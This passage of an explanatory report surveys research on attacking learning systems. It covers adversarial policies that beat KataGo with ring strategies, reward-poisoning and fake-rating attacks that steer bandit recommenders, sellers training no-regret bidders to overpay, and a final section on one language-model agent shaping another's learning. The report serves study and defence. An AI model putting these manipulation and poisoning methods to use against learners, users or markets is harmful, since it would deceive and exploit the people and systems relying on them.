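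Using the same strategy, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. Keeping a network private may therefore not be enough to protect it, because an attacker can practise on a similar public one.

A frozen system is at a disadvantage because an attacker can experiment on a copy for as long as the money lasts, and the copy does not improve however many games it loses. Any strategy that works will then work on every other copy. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that one-off robustness tests before release turn a system into "a fixed target ripe for novel attacks", and they want systems to keep improving through controlled stress tests after release. KataGo fits their description well. It had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used either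 weakness before them, but the ring strategy worked reliably once found.

Freezing the network did limit the damage. KataGo played just as well against everyone else, however many games the adversary won. By contrast, poisoning SpamBayes affected all later mail.

### Repairing it with more training

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to repair the flaw by starting 0.08 per cent of the self-play games from positions where the ring strategy was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

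*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. The first defence alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the latest KataGo.

The researchers' other defence was to train a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points on the board directly. They chose it because KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it combines information from small neighbouring areas, and Wu had suggested that this might explain its trouble with large rings. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each version.

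| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
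| Nine-round version | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine-round version | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine-round version | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but one of these attackers used some form of the ring strategy. The exception won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating earlier positions to stop KataGo from recovering. KataGo had the information it needed to avoid the trap, because one of the network's inputs marks the moves this rule forbids.

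The rings differed in size, in position and in the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, and an amateur can defend against the attacks practically every time. Capturing the stones inside the ring first is enough to defeat several of them. Against the attacker that won 81 per cent of games, a player only has to avoid filling their own group's last liberty. KataGo had trained on many examples of rings, but what it learned didn't carry over reliably to slightly different ones.

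Attackers could also build on earlier training. The one that beat the May 2024 network was the May 2023 attacker, trained for about 290 more GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the network it beat. By then, KataGo had been training on ring positions for almost a year and a half.

The repairs did help, since the nine-round version beat every earlier adversary from its own training, and more search protected it from some new ones. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another attacker's win rate fell from 91.5 per cent to 5 per cent, and the web page *Iterated adversarial training* notes that changing one of KataGo's default settings defeats that attacker completely. Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to beat them. But the defender has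 to deal with every attack that somebody might find, because an attacker needs only one.

This hardening made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original, undefended network won 66 per cent of its games against the nine-round version when both used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues accepted some loss of strength by playing 18 per cent of the games in each round against the latest adversary, while Wu used well under 1 per cent. They point out that ordinary strength and robustness don't fundamentally conflict in Go, since a perfect player would have both. The loss seems to come from this way of training.

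The vision transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks cause the flaw. The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5 per cent of games against it, and further training produced the attacker that won 78 per cent. The attacker's figure of 467 per cent in the table is so high because it includes the original adversary's training. The extra training took about 410 GPU-days. Training the transformer program took 563, which was small by KataGo's standards.

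Mixing the two designs may help somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a mixed network and a purely convolutional one on human games, then tested both against the original adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary's success rate was 70 per cent against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed one. But nobody trained a new attacker against the mixed network, and KataGo's retrained networks had also done well against the original adversary.

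The same caution applies to KataGo's newer transformer networks. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The notice is about ordinary games, at which KataGo was already superhuman when it was losing to the ring strategy.

### Does self-play leave gaps?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is a cause of the weakness. Idealised forms of self-play lead in theory to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a program that only plays opponents with its own habits may never reach the positions where those habits fail.

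Training against a wider range of opponents is one possible remedy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments, first published in 2024, that tested this in a fighting game. Players trained this way were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode. But a newly trained opponent learned to beat each of them more than half the time, and people could beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

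*GARIP* (2026) looks at a different problem with self-play. Training can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. The proposed fix ties the learner to a running average of its past play. The researchers tested this by freezing each trained player and measuring how often a freshly trained opponent could beat it. The fix made players harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello, but weaker in a small piece-dropping game where training didn't go round in circles.

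### The objection that training caused the flaw

One could object that KataGo is a poor example of a system that doesn't learn. It learned everything it knows, including the mistake about rings, so perhaps learning made it fragile.

Wu's account of the mistake gives this objection some force. In *Ars Technica article about go*, the forum user luigi quotes Wu's theory that the network judges whether a group is safe by following its stones in every direction and adding up liberties until it reaches the ends. Wu calls this an oversimplification. A ring has no ends, so the network goes round again and counts the same liberties more than once. Suppose a ring has four liberties and the enemy group it is racing to capture has six. The ring will normally lose the race, but if the network goes round twice, it counts eight liberties and judges the ring to be safe. Wu estimates that the shortcut works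 in more than 99.9 per cent of positions in natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

Training therefore produced the flaw, but nobody had fed KataGo false data. Its games were real and their results were correct, but they contained too few rings of stones. This case supports the claim that learned behaviour can fail badly where the training data is thin, but not the argument that learning makes a system fragile because hostile people can supply some of the data.

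KataGo also learned poorly from the correction. A novice can defend against the ring strategy after a short explanation, while KataGo still lost to new versions of it after more than a year of extra examples. KataGo was not adaptable enough in this respect. A program that drew the general lesson from a few rings would also have been more robust.

Some repairs don't need learning. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped the first adversary completely, but in that case the researchers could state exactly what KataGo should do. As their web page *Adversarial policies in Go* notes, the ring flaw has been much harder to fix, and the attempts to remove it have all relied on further training.

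Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might also update its defences while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, so the attacker would no longer have a fixed target. But if the program learned from its opponents' games, those opponents would choose some of its training data, and one might lose on purpose to teach it a bad habit. Wu's repairs avoided this risk. Online players found new kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and some of those positions went into the training data, but KataGo learned from them by playing against itself.

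## Trial-and-error learners whose rewards are tampered with

A website that is learning which advertisement to show measures how good each ad is by showing it to visitors and counting clicks. Unlike KataGo, it can't train against itself, so all its training data comes from strangers.

Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", an old name for a slot machine. A learner chooses one of *K* options in each of *T* rounds, without knowing the average reward of any option. It sees only the reward of the option it chose. Suppose visitors click on ad A 5 per cent of the time and on ad B 3 per cent. The site loses clicks on average when it shows B, but if it drops an ad after only a few showings, it may drop the better one because of bad luck.

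Regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best fixed choice would have earned, measures how well a learner copes with this. In a bandit problem, it comes to

$$R(T) = \sum_i \Delta_i \, \mathbb{E}[N_i(T)]$$

where Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is than the best one on average, and *N*ᵢ(*T*) is how often the learner chose it. Showing B 500 times costs about 10 clicks. A site that never learned would have regret that grows in proportion to *T*, while the regret of a good algorithm grows only with log *T*.

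Two standard algorithms manage this. One, called ε-greedy, picks the option with the best record, except in a shrinking share of rounds when it picks at random. The other, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each option a bonus for having a short record and picks the highest total:

$$\text{average reward of } i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

Here *t* is the current round and σ is the amount of random noise in the rewards.

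### Why an efficient learner is cheap to mislead

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, put an attacker between the learner and the world. In each round the attacker sees which option the learner chose and what it really earned, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker's aim is to make the learner choose one particular bad option, the target, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. (Opponents can also exploit a learner without falsifying anything, as some do in auctions.)

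The attack is easiest to follow if the attacker knows the true averages:

1. When the learner chooses the target, the attacker does nothing. When it chooses anything else, the attacker lowers the reward by enough to make that option look slightly worse than the target.
2. The learner now receives exactly the rewards it would get in an honest problem where the target is the best option.
3. A learner with logarithmic regret rarely chooses options that look inferior. If its regret is at most *c* log *T*, it can choose an option that looks worse by Δ at most (*c*/Δ) log *T* times.
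4. The attacker only has to falsify rewards in those rounds, so the total amount of falsification also grows with log *T*.

An attacker who makes the good options look bad needs to falsify few rewards, because an efficient learner stops trying those options. Raising the target option's rewards instead would take far more tampering, since the attacker would have to do it in nearly every round.

An ε-greedy learner that chooses between two options and explores at random with probability 1/*t* in round *t* tries the option that looks worse about 5 times in 10,000 rounds and about 7 times in 1,000,000. The attacker therefore has to falsify only about two more rewards over the longer run, and the falsified share falls from about one round in 2,000 to less than one in 100,000. In a simulation with these settings, Jun and colleagues got the learner to choose the bad option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds,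 compared with 6 without the attack. UCB, also under attack, chose the bad option in all but two of ten million rounds.

A real attacker wouldn't know the options' average rewards, but can estimate them from the true rewards it observes. Jun and colleagues showed how to do this against ε-greedy and UCB. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm. The attacker estimates how much better each option is than the target, adds a margin for error, and subtracts the result from the reward whenever the learner chooses that option instead of the target. This works against any learner with logarithmic regret, and the total change to the rewards still grows with log *T*. Against UCB, though, that total is much larger than for an attack designed for UCB.

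Attacking UCB can take even less tampering. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total change in rewards to roughly the square root of log *T*, and proved that an attack on ε-greedy can't get below log *T*. The difference seems to come from ε-greedy's random rounds. Because ε-greedy keeps trying every option regardless of what it has seen, the attacker has to keep altering rewards, while one large change to an early reward can keep UCB away from an option almost indefinitely.

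However, the attacker has to falsify the reward by a very large amount. If *T* is a million and σ is 0.5, the simplest version of Zuo's attack needs a false reward more than 5 below the target's average, on a scale where a click counts as 1 and no click as 0. No advertising system would accept such a value. Jun and colleagues also assumed that the attacker could lower a reward by any amount, and noted that bounded rewards would need a new analysis.

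### Learners that tolerate limited tampering

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, asked what a learner can guarantee if the total tampering is at most *C*. They calculate this total by adding up the largest change made to any option's reward in each round. One of their examples is click fraud, in which a bot repeatedly searches for terms that bring up a rival's ad and never clicks on it.

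The starting point is an algorithm that tries all the options in turn and permanently drops an option once its record is clearly worse than another's. An attacker can make it drop the best option, and never recover, by corrupting the rewards in the first few rounds. The number of rounds the attacker must corrupt grows with log *T*, where *T* is the total number of rounds.

The simplest fix is to require more evidence. Tampering that totals *C* can shift an average over *n* tries by at most *C*/*n*, so the learner adds *C*/*n* to its margin of error. If *C* is 100, the learner must show an ad 5,000 times to bring *C*/*n* down to 0.02, the true gap between ads A and B. It needs that many showings even if nobody is tampering.

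Lykouris and colleagues avoid most of this waiting by running a fast copy of the algorithm alongside a slow one. In each round the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/*C*. The attacker has to commit before knowing which copy will run, so on average only about one unit of tampering reaches the slow copy. Its decisions are therefore trustworthy, and whenever it drops an option, the fast copy has to drop it too. If *C* is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ *T* copies (20 for a million rounds), each used half as often as the one before. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) describes the first copy as "the fastest but also the most susceptible to corruptions" and the last as the most robust but slowest to learn.

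With this design, regret grows in proportion to *C*, but the multiplier is large when the options are close in quality. Gupta and colleagues reduced it with an algorithm that never drops an option for good. It works in stages of increasing length, tries the apparently poor options a few times in each stage, and judges them only on the stage just before. An early lie therefore wears off. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

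$$R(T) \lesssim KC + \sum_i \frac{1}{\Delta_i}$$

For ads A and B, this reduces the multiplier on *C* from about 100 to 2. When *C* is zero, as in ordinary learning, the guarantee is worse than UCB's by only a logarithmic factor.

No learner can avoid losses that grow with *C*. Lykouris and colleagues show this with two options, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. If an attacker makes them look identical for the first *C* rounds, the rewards in those rounds contain no information about which option is better, so any learner can only guess and loses *C*/2 on average.

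Limiting regret also does not fully limit manipulation. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) points out that if two products are almost equally good, a seller can get a recommender to show one of them every time while the recommender's regret stays small. Over 10,000 rounds, always choosing an option that is worse by 0.01 adds up to a regret of only 100. This equals the square root of the number of rounds, which is within the normal range for algorithms that make no assumptions about where rewards come from.

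### Who moves first

Jun and colleagues showed that a tiny amount of tampering can control a learner's choices, while Lykouris and colleagues built learners that a tiny amount barely affects. Both results are correct because the attackers act at different times. Jun's attacker sees the learner's choice and then decides whether to falsify the reward. Lykouris's attacker must set the false rewards for every option before the learner makes its random choice.

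*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) explains how much it matters whether the attacker sees the learner's choice before acting. Choosing at random protects the learner only if the attacker can't. If the attacker wants to keep the best option looking bad and can see each choice, it has to falsify a reward only when the learner tries that option, which soon becomes rare. An attacker who must act first doesn't know when that will happen, so it has to falsify the option's reward in every round. Over a million rounds, that is a million falsified rewards, compared with perhaps a dozen for the attacker who sees the choices.

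Click fraud falls between the two models. Like Jun's attacker, a bot sees the ad before deciding whether to click, but it cannot control what real visitors do.

Learning quickly makes a system easier to manipulate when the attacker moves second. Wang and colleagues state a general rule, adapted from earlier proofs: if a learner's regret is *R*(*T*) without interference, an attacker with a budget proportional to *R*(*T*) can make its regret grow in proportion to *T*. Over a million rounds, that budget is about 14 times some constant for a learner with logarithmic regret, and about 1,000 times a constant for one whose regret grows with the square root of *T*. The second learner is harder to mislead because it spends more rounds on options that look inferior, and the attacker has to falsify those rounds too.

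Wang and colleagues also built learners for this harder setting. Without knowing *C* in advance, one of them keeps regret to about

$$\sqrt{KT} + KC^2$$

The protection adds the first term to the learner's regret even if no attack ever comes. If the designer knows a limit on *C*, a learner can lower its regret to about log *T* divided by the gaps between options, plus *KC*. Wang and colleagues prove that some attack always forces a loss of order *KC*, so the *KC* term can't be improved much. An attacker who moves first causes a loss of only about *C*, so with ten options, an attacker with the same budget can cause about ten times as much loss by moving second.

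### Attackers who can only add fake ratings

A restaurant owner who wants better placement in a recommendation app can't change other people's ratings but can open fake accounts. Neither model covers this case. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who can only add fake records. Each record must have a valid rating but can be for any option.

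UCB is still easy to steer in this setting. Suppose fake ratings have pushed a rival's average below the target's by a margin that depends on a number δ. With high probability, UCB then doesn't choose the rival until about round exp(*N*δ²), where *N* is the rival's total number of ratings, real and fake. If δ is 0.1, that is about round 22,000 when the rival has 1,000 ratings and about round 1.2 million when it has 1,400.

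Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, restrict the attacker further. All the fake ratings must go in before launch, among the old records that the company uses to give its learner a head start, and every rating after that is honest. The attacker can praise the target or criticise its rivals. Praise fades as honest ratings accumulate, so on a scale from 0 to 1, keeping the target's average up by ρ for *T* rounds takes about *T*ρ fake ratings. But the higher the target's average, the fewer fake ratings it takes to keep the rivals below it. If the target's true average is close to zero, the total is roughly

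$$T\rho + \frac{9\sigma^2(K-1)\log T}{\rho^2}$$

This is smallest when the first term is twice the second, so two-thirds of the fake ratings should praise the target. That fits research the paper cites on dishonest Amazon sellers, who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews.

In a test on real film ratings, the target was *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 raters had liked. After the attack, UCB recommended *Glitter* in every round. But with ten films and a million rounds, the formula gives about 124,000 fake ratings, or one for every eight rounds. If the attacker knew that the target's average was at least 0.3, about 3,000 would be enough, so a mediocre product is much easier to promote than a terrible one.

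The table shows how the amount of tampering in an attack changes when *T* rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The first three rows and the last give the total change to rewards, and the fourth gives the number of fake ratings.

| Attack | Cost grows with | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|
| On UCB, with false rewards of any size (Zuo) | √(log *T*) | 1.2 times |
| On any learner with logarithmic regret (Liu and Shroff) | log *T* | 1.5 times |
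| On a learner with √*T* regret, if the target is never close to the worst possible result (Ma and Zhou) | √*T* | 10 times |
| Fake ratings before launch, for a target near the bottom of the scale (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) | *T*^(2/3) × (log *T*)^(1/3) | 25 times |
| By an attacker who has to commit before each choice (Wang and colleagues) | *T* | 100 times |

The learner in the film test treated all its old records as accurate. Zeng and colleagues suggest that discounting or auditing them might help, but genuine old records give the learner its head start, so discounting them would slow it down. Nobody has yet worked out how much these measures would protect the learner or how much they would slow it down.

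### Problems in which cheap tampering fails

In the attacks so far, the attacker could make one option look worse without affecting the others, but this isn't always possible. Suppose an ad comes in small, medium and large, and the learner assumes that the click rate changes in a straight line with size. The medium ad's predicted rate is then always halfway between the other two, so no amount of falsified clicks can make the learner rate it above both.

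Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, turned this kind of obstacle into an exact test. They study decisions made in sequence, where each action affects the situations that follow, and where rewards and the chances of reaching each new situation are weighted sums of known features. The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy, which is a rule giving an action for each situation. A cheap attack is possible if and only if there is a set of false reward weights that meets three conditions:

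- In every situation that the target policy reaches, its action beats every alternative by a positive margin, counting later rewards as well.
- The target policy's own actions earn exactly what they really earn, so the attacker pays nothing once the learner complies.
- The weights stay within the normal size limit.

A computer can check this by solving a standard kind of optimisation problem. If such weights exist, the attacker can steer any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, using an amount of tampering that becomes negligible per round. If they don't exist, the total tampering needed to steer a standard learner for such problems grows in proportion to *T*, even though that learner has no special defences.

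Not every algorithm is safe in such an environment. Jun's attack would still work on a learner that ignored ad size and kept three separate averages. The straight-line assumption protects the first learner, but it also prevents that learner from ever discovering that visitors prefer medium ads, if they do. The learner with separate averages would discover this.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks. The attacker tried to make a two-legged robot run backwards, send a car up the wrong hill, and hold a pendulum out sideways instead of upright. These tasks aren't linear, so the researchers trained a neural network to describe each one in an approximately linear way. When the test predicted that an attack would work, the learner learned the attacker's policy in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. The attack failed in 88 to 93 per cent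 of cases where the test predicted resistance.

The attack therefore succeeded in roughly one in ten of the cases classed as "resistant". The network's training is partly random, and the same task was vulnerable in some runs and resistant in others. Resistance depends at least as much on the learner's description of the task as on the task itself, and according to the paper, the guarantee may not carry over to the original, non-linear problem. A designer might be able to train several descriptions and keep one that tests as resistant, but would have to repeat the test for each target an attacker might choose. In the ad example, an attacker can't promote the medium size but could still promote the large one with little tampering, by making the line slope upwards.

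## Bidders that learn from past auctions

Search engines auction advertising space each time somebody types in a query, and many advertisers bid with software that learns from earlier results. The seller sets the prices this software learns from, so a seller who understands how it learns can choose prices that train it to overpay, without falsifying any data.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies the simplest case, with one seller, one buyer and one item for sale in each of *T* rounds. This case can arise in practice. A start-up that advertises next to searches for its own name may be the only bidder, but the search engine can still set a minimum price and adjust it based on past bids. The paper also cites research on the search engine Bing, where most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning, meaning that their average regret shrinks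 towards zero.

Suppose the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. Over 1,200 rounds, its total value is 600. A seller who could see the value before each round would charge that amount and collect all 600, but only the buyer knows it. The item sells every time at a fixed price of 1/4, half the time at 1/2 and a quarter of the time at 1, so each of these prices brings in 300. No other fixed price does better, so not knowing the value costs the seller half of the possible revenue.

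### A buyer who goes by past averages

A mean-based learner almost always picks the option that has done best on average so far. To make this exact, write σ for the total reward that an option would have earned up to the current round. A learner is mean-based if, for some small γ that shrinks towards zero as *T* grows,

$$\sigma_i < \sigma_j - \gamma T \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(\text{learner picks } i) \le \gamma$$

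Many standard algorithms fit this description, including Multiplicative Weights, which becomes more likely to choose an option each time that option earns a reward. In the auction, the buyer keeps separate totals for each value the item can have.

In Braverman and colleagues' example, the buyer can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item. The seller charges nothing for the item in the first 600 rounds and 1 in the last 600.

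| Item's value to the buyer | Rounds with that value | Gain while the item is free | Loss per purchase afterwards | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 600 | 75 | 3/4 | Stops buying at about round 800 |
| 1/2 | 300 | 75 | 1/2 | Buys to the end, when the gain has just run out |
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 0 | Buys to the end |

The buyer pays 1 in every round from 601 to 800, which brings in 200. The buyer still pays 1 in half of the last 400 rounds, which brings in another 200. The total of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price earns.

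When the item is worth 1/2, the buyer pays twice its value throughout the second half of the game. This is still no-regret learning, because the buyer's total profit from all the rounds with that value is zero, the same as from never bidding. Braverman and colleagues point out that overpaying is obviously a mistake only to someone who knows the price schedule. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are the new norm or an anomaly.

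With more possible bids, the seller can take almost everything. For any ε above zero, Braverman and colleagues prove that some schedule of prices earns at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times \text{average value}\times T - o(T)$$

from any mean-based buyer, where *o*(*T*) is an amount that becomes negligible per round. Each bid is a bargain for a while and then a bad deal. The seller times these periods so that the buyer buys in every round, whatever the item is worth, and has almost no gain left at the end. In the example, the revenue approaches 600.

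The seller sets the whole schedule before the first round. Because of how the buyer learns, the same schedule works for any distribution of the buyer's values, so the seller doesn't need to know that distribution, the value in each round, or even what the buyer has bid.

Never bidding more than the item is worth, which is sensible in ordinary search auctions anyway, helps protect the buyer, but the seller can still profit by lowering the minimum price over time. Suppose a bid of 1/2 always wins and costs 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 loses for the first 400 rounds, then wins and costs 1/4. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because the total gain from bidding 1/4 starts growing 400 rounds late and only catches up in the last round. The seller collects 350.

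Braverman and colleagues' remedy is to also compare the buyer's gain with what it would have gained by acting as if the item were worth less. In the first auction, when the item was worth 1/2, the buyer gained nothing, but it would have gained 50 by acting as if the item were worth 1/4 and stopping at round 800. The improved algorithm ensures that the buyer has no regret of this kind either.

| How the buyer learns | Most the seller can take, out of 600 |
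|---|---|
| Mean-based | Nearly 600 |
| Mean-based, but never bids above the item's value | About 350 |
| Also compares itself with how it bids at lower values | About 300, the same as with a fixed price |

### Manipulation in other games

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) defines manipulability for any repeated game. The Stackelberg value is the most an opponent can earn per round by announcing a strategy in advance and sticking to it, while the learner gives the best reply. In the auction, this is the revenue from the best fixed price. A learning algorithm is manipulable if there is some game in which an opponent can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount per round that doesn't shrink to zero as the game goes on.

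The benchmark is natural because an opponent can get roughly that much against any no-regret learner under mild assumptions, as *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves. The opponent repeats the announced strategy until the learner settles on the best reply.

Mean-based learners can give away much more. In the game below, which Hartline uses for the proof, the opponent chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's. (The 0.1 can be any small positive number.)

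| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Down while the learner plays Right. But the learner will choose Middle if it expects the opponent to play Down more than half the time, so the opponent can't earn more than 0 by announcing a strategy.

Suppose the opponent plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. The learner stays on Left for about 50 more rounds, until Left's lead is gone, and then moves to Right. Middle now earns 1 per round, but its total doesn't get back to zero until the last round. The opponent collects 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, for a total of 900. The learner ends with zero, but it would also have earned zero by playing Middle or Right throughout, so its regret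 is zero.

Old evidence causes the problem here, but a learner that reacts faster can have the opposite problem. In Hartline's example, an algorithm that always chooses the option with the highest total reward so far can earn nothing if the rewards alternate in the right way, while either fixed option would have earned about half of the maximum. A lower learning rate protects against such swings but makes the algorithm slower to adapt. Multiplicative Weights balances the two well enough to guarantee low regret, but it can still be manipulated.

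### A separate record for each choice

Swap regret is a stricter test. It asks how much the learner would have gained by replacing one of its choices with another wherever it made that choice. If *b*ₜ is the learner's choice in round *t* and *u*ₜ gives the payoffs in that round, then

$$\text{swap regret} = \max_f \sum_t \big[u_t(f(b_t)) - u_t(b_t)\big]$$

where *f* is any rule that names a replacement for each option. In the game above the learner's swap regret is 450, because Middle would have earned 1 more in each of the 450 rounds on Right.

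A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret per round shrinks towards zero. In effect, it keeps a separate record for each of its choices. When it moves to Right, it starts a new record in which Middle is ahead almost immediately, so it switches to Middle and the opponent starts losing 2 per round.

Deng and colleagues prove that no opponent can do better than the Stackelberg value against such a learner, apart from an amount that vanishes per round. The idea of the proof is short:

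1. Sort the rounds into piles according to what the learner chose.
2. Within each pile, work out how often the opponent made each move. This gives a mixed strategy.
3. The learner's choice must be close to the best reply to that mixed strategy, or swapping it for another would have brought a large gain.
4. The opponent therefore did about as well in that pile as by announcing the mixed strategy and receiving that reply. By definition, this can't beat the Stackelberg value.
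5. Since no pile beats the Stackelberg value, neither does the average over all of them.

This limits what the opponent can gain from changing strategy over time. The learner may still end up with very little, even against an opponent who commits to a strategy in advance.

Deng and colleagues show that ordinary no-regret learning is enough to prevent the manipulation above if the learner has only two options, or if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

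Otherwise the protection has a price in learning speed. The standard method runs one ordinary learning algorithm for each option and combines their advice. With *k* options, *n* rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline gives these guarantees on regret per round:

$$\text{ordinary: } 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{swap: } 2\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{n}}$$

With *k* options, reaching the same guaranteed level takes *k* times as many rounds, so a learner with ten options may need ten times as long. These are worst-case limits, and the difference could be smaller in practice.

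The protection can also take a long time to work, and a learner is easiest to exploit on choices that matter little to it but a lot to someone else. Hartline describes a game in which the learner prefers one option to another by only 0.01, but the opponent earns 1 per round if the learner picks the wrong one. The Stackelberg value is 0, yet while the learner's swap regret is 0.005 per round, the opponent can earn up to 0.5 per round. Cutting that to 0.05 requires a tenfold reduction in regret, which takes a hundred times as many rounds at the rates above.

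Hartline also notes that avoiding swap regret isn't enough in games with private information or several moves in sequence. The auction involves private information, so Braverman and colleagues' remedy makes the buyer compare its behaviour across values as well as across bids.

### Several learners, and opponents with limited computing power

Having several learners creates a new weakness. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a marketplace owner who faces many sellers, each using its own pricing algorithm, may be able to manipulate them jointly even if each seller avoids swap regret.

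In one example, two learners each try to match the owner's choice of 0 or 1, and the owner wants the learners to differ from each other. If the owner picks at random with fixed odds, chance runs of 0s or 1s pull both learners in the same direction, so they agree more often than not. If the owner alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to fifty-fifty and differ in about half of the rounds. The proof guarantees an advantage of only about 0.00001 per round, although the real advantage may be larger.

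Collina and colleagues found algorithms that prevent joint manipulation, but in every round the learners have to compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. They also proved that no fast algorithm can provide this protection in every game unless a standard assumption in computer science is false.

Single-item auctions are easier. Braverman and colleagues' remedy still works when several bidders use it. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) aims to design other learning algorithms for bidders that limit the auctioneer to the most revenue it could earn without manipulation. According to Collina and colleagues, a broad class of algorithms does this if bidders learn in terms of their value's rank among the values they might have had.

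Opponents face computing limits too. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) shows that even an opponent who knows a mean-based learner's exact rule can't always find a nearly optimal plan in a reasonable time, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is weak protection because the proof uses games whose number of options grows with the number of rounds, and because an opponent may not need the best plan. In the auction and the three-option game, changing course once, halfway through, was enough.

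### When it pays to be manipulable

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) gives qualified support to the view that everyone should use no-swap-regret algorithms. In the paper, one algorithm dominates another if a learner using the first does at least about as well against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it. No-swap-regret algorithms are always Pareto-optimal, but Multiplicative Weights is dominated in some games.

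Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe each learning algorithm by its "menu", the set of long-run outcomes an opponent can bring about by playing against it. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every other no-regret algorithm has that menu or a larger one. The extra outcomes may let the opponent exploit the learner, but they can also include some that benefit both sides. The paper cites work on contracts in which both parties earn more when the learner uses a manipulable algorithm.

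A learner that knows something about its likely opponents can choose which extra outcomes to offer. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025), the learner knows the odds of facing each type of opponent but not which type it is facing. The algorithm offers an outcome designed for each type and switches to no-swap-regret learning if the opponent departs from all of them. The best no-regret algorithm of this kind can be computed efficiently.

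### Language models that shape each other's learning

Experiments with language models have produced both exploitation and mutual benefit. In opponent shaping, a player chooses its moves partly for their effect on what the other player learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tried this with two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from 2024.

One copy was a "naive learner", which treated the other player as a fixed part of its environment. It saw the rules and the latest pair of moves, and a standard reinforcement-learning method updated its weights after every 20-round game. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes. Training rewarded the shaper for its total over five consecutive games, so it could benefit from changing how the naive learner played in later games.

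The agents played these games:

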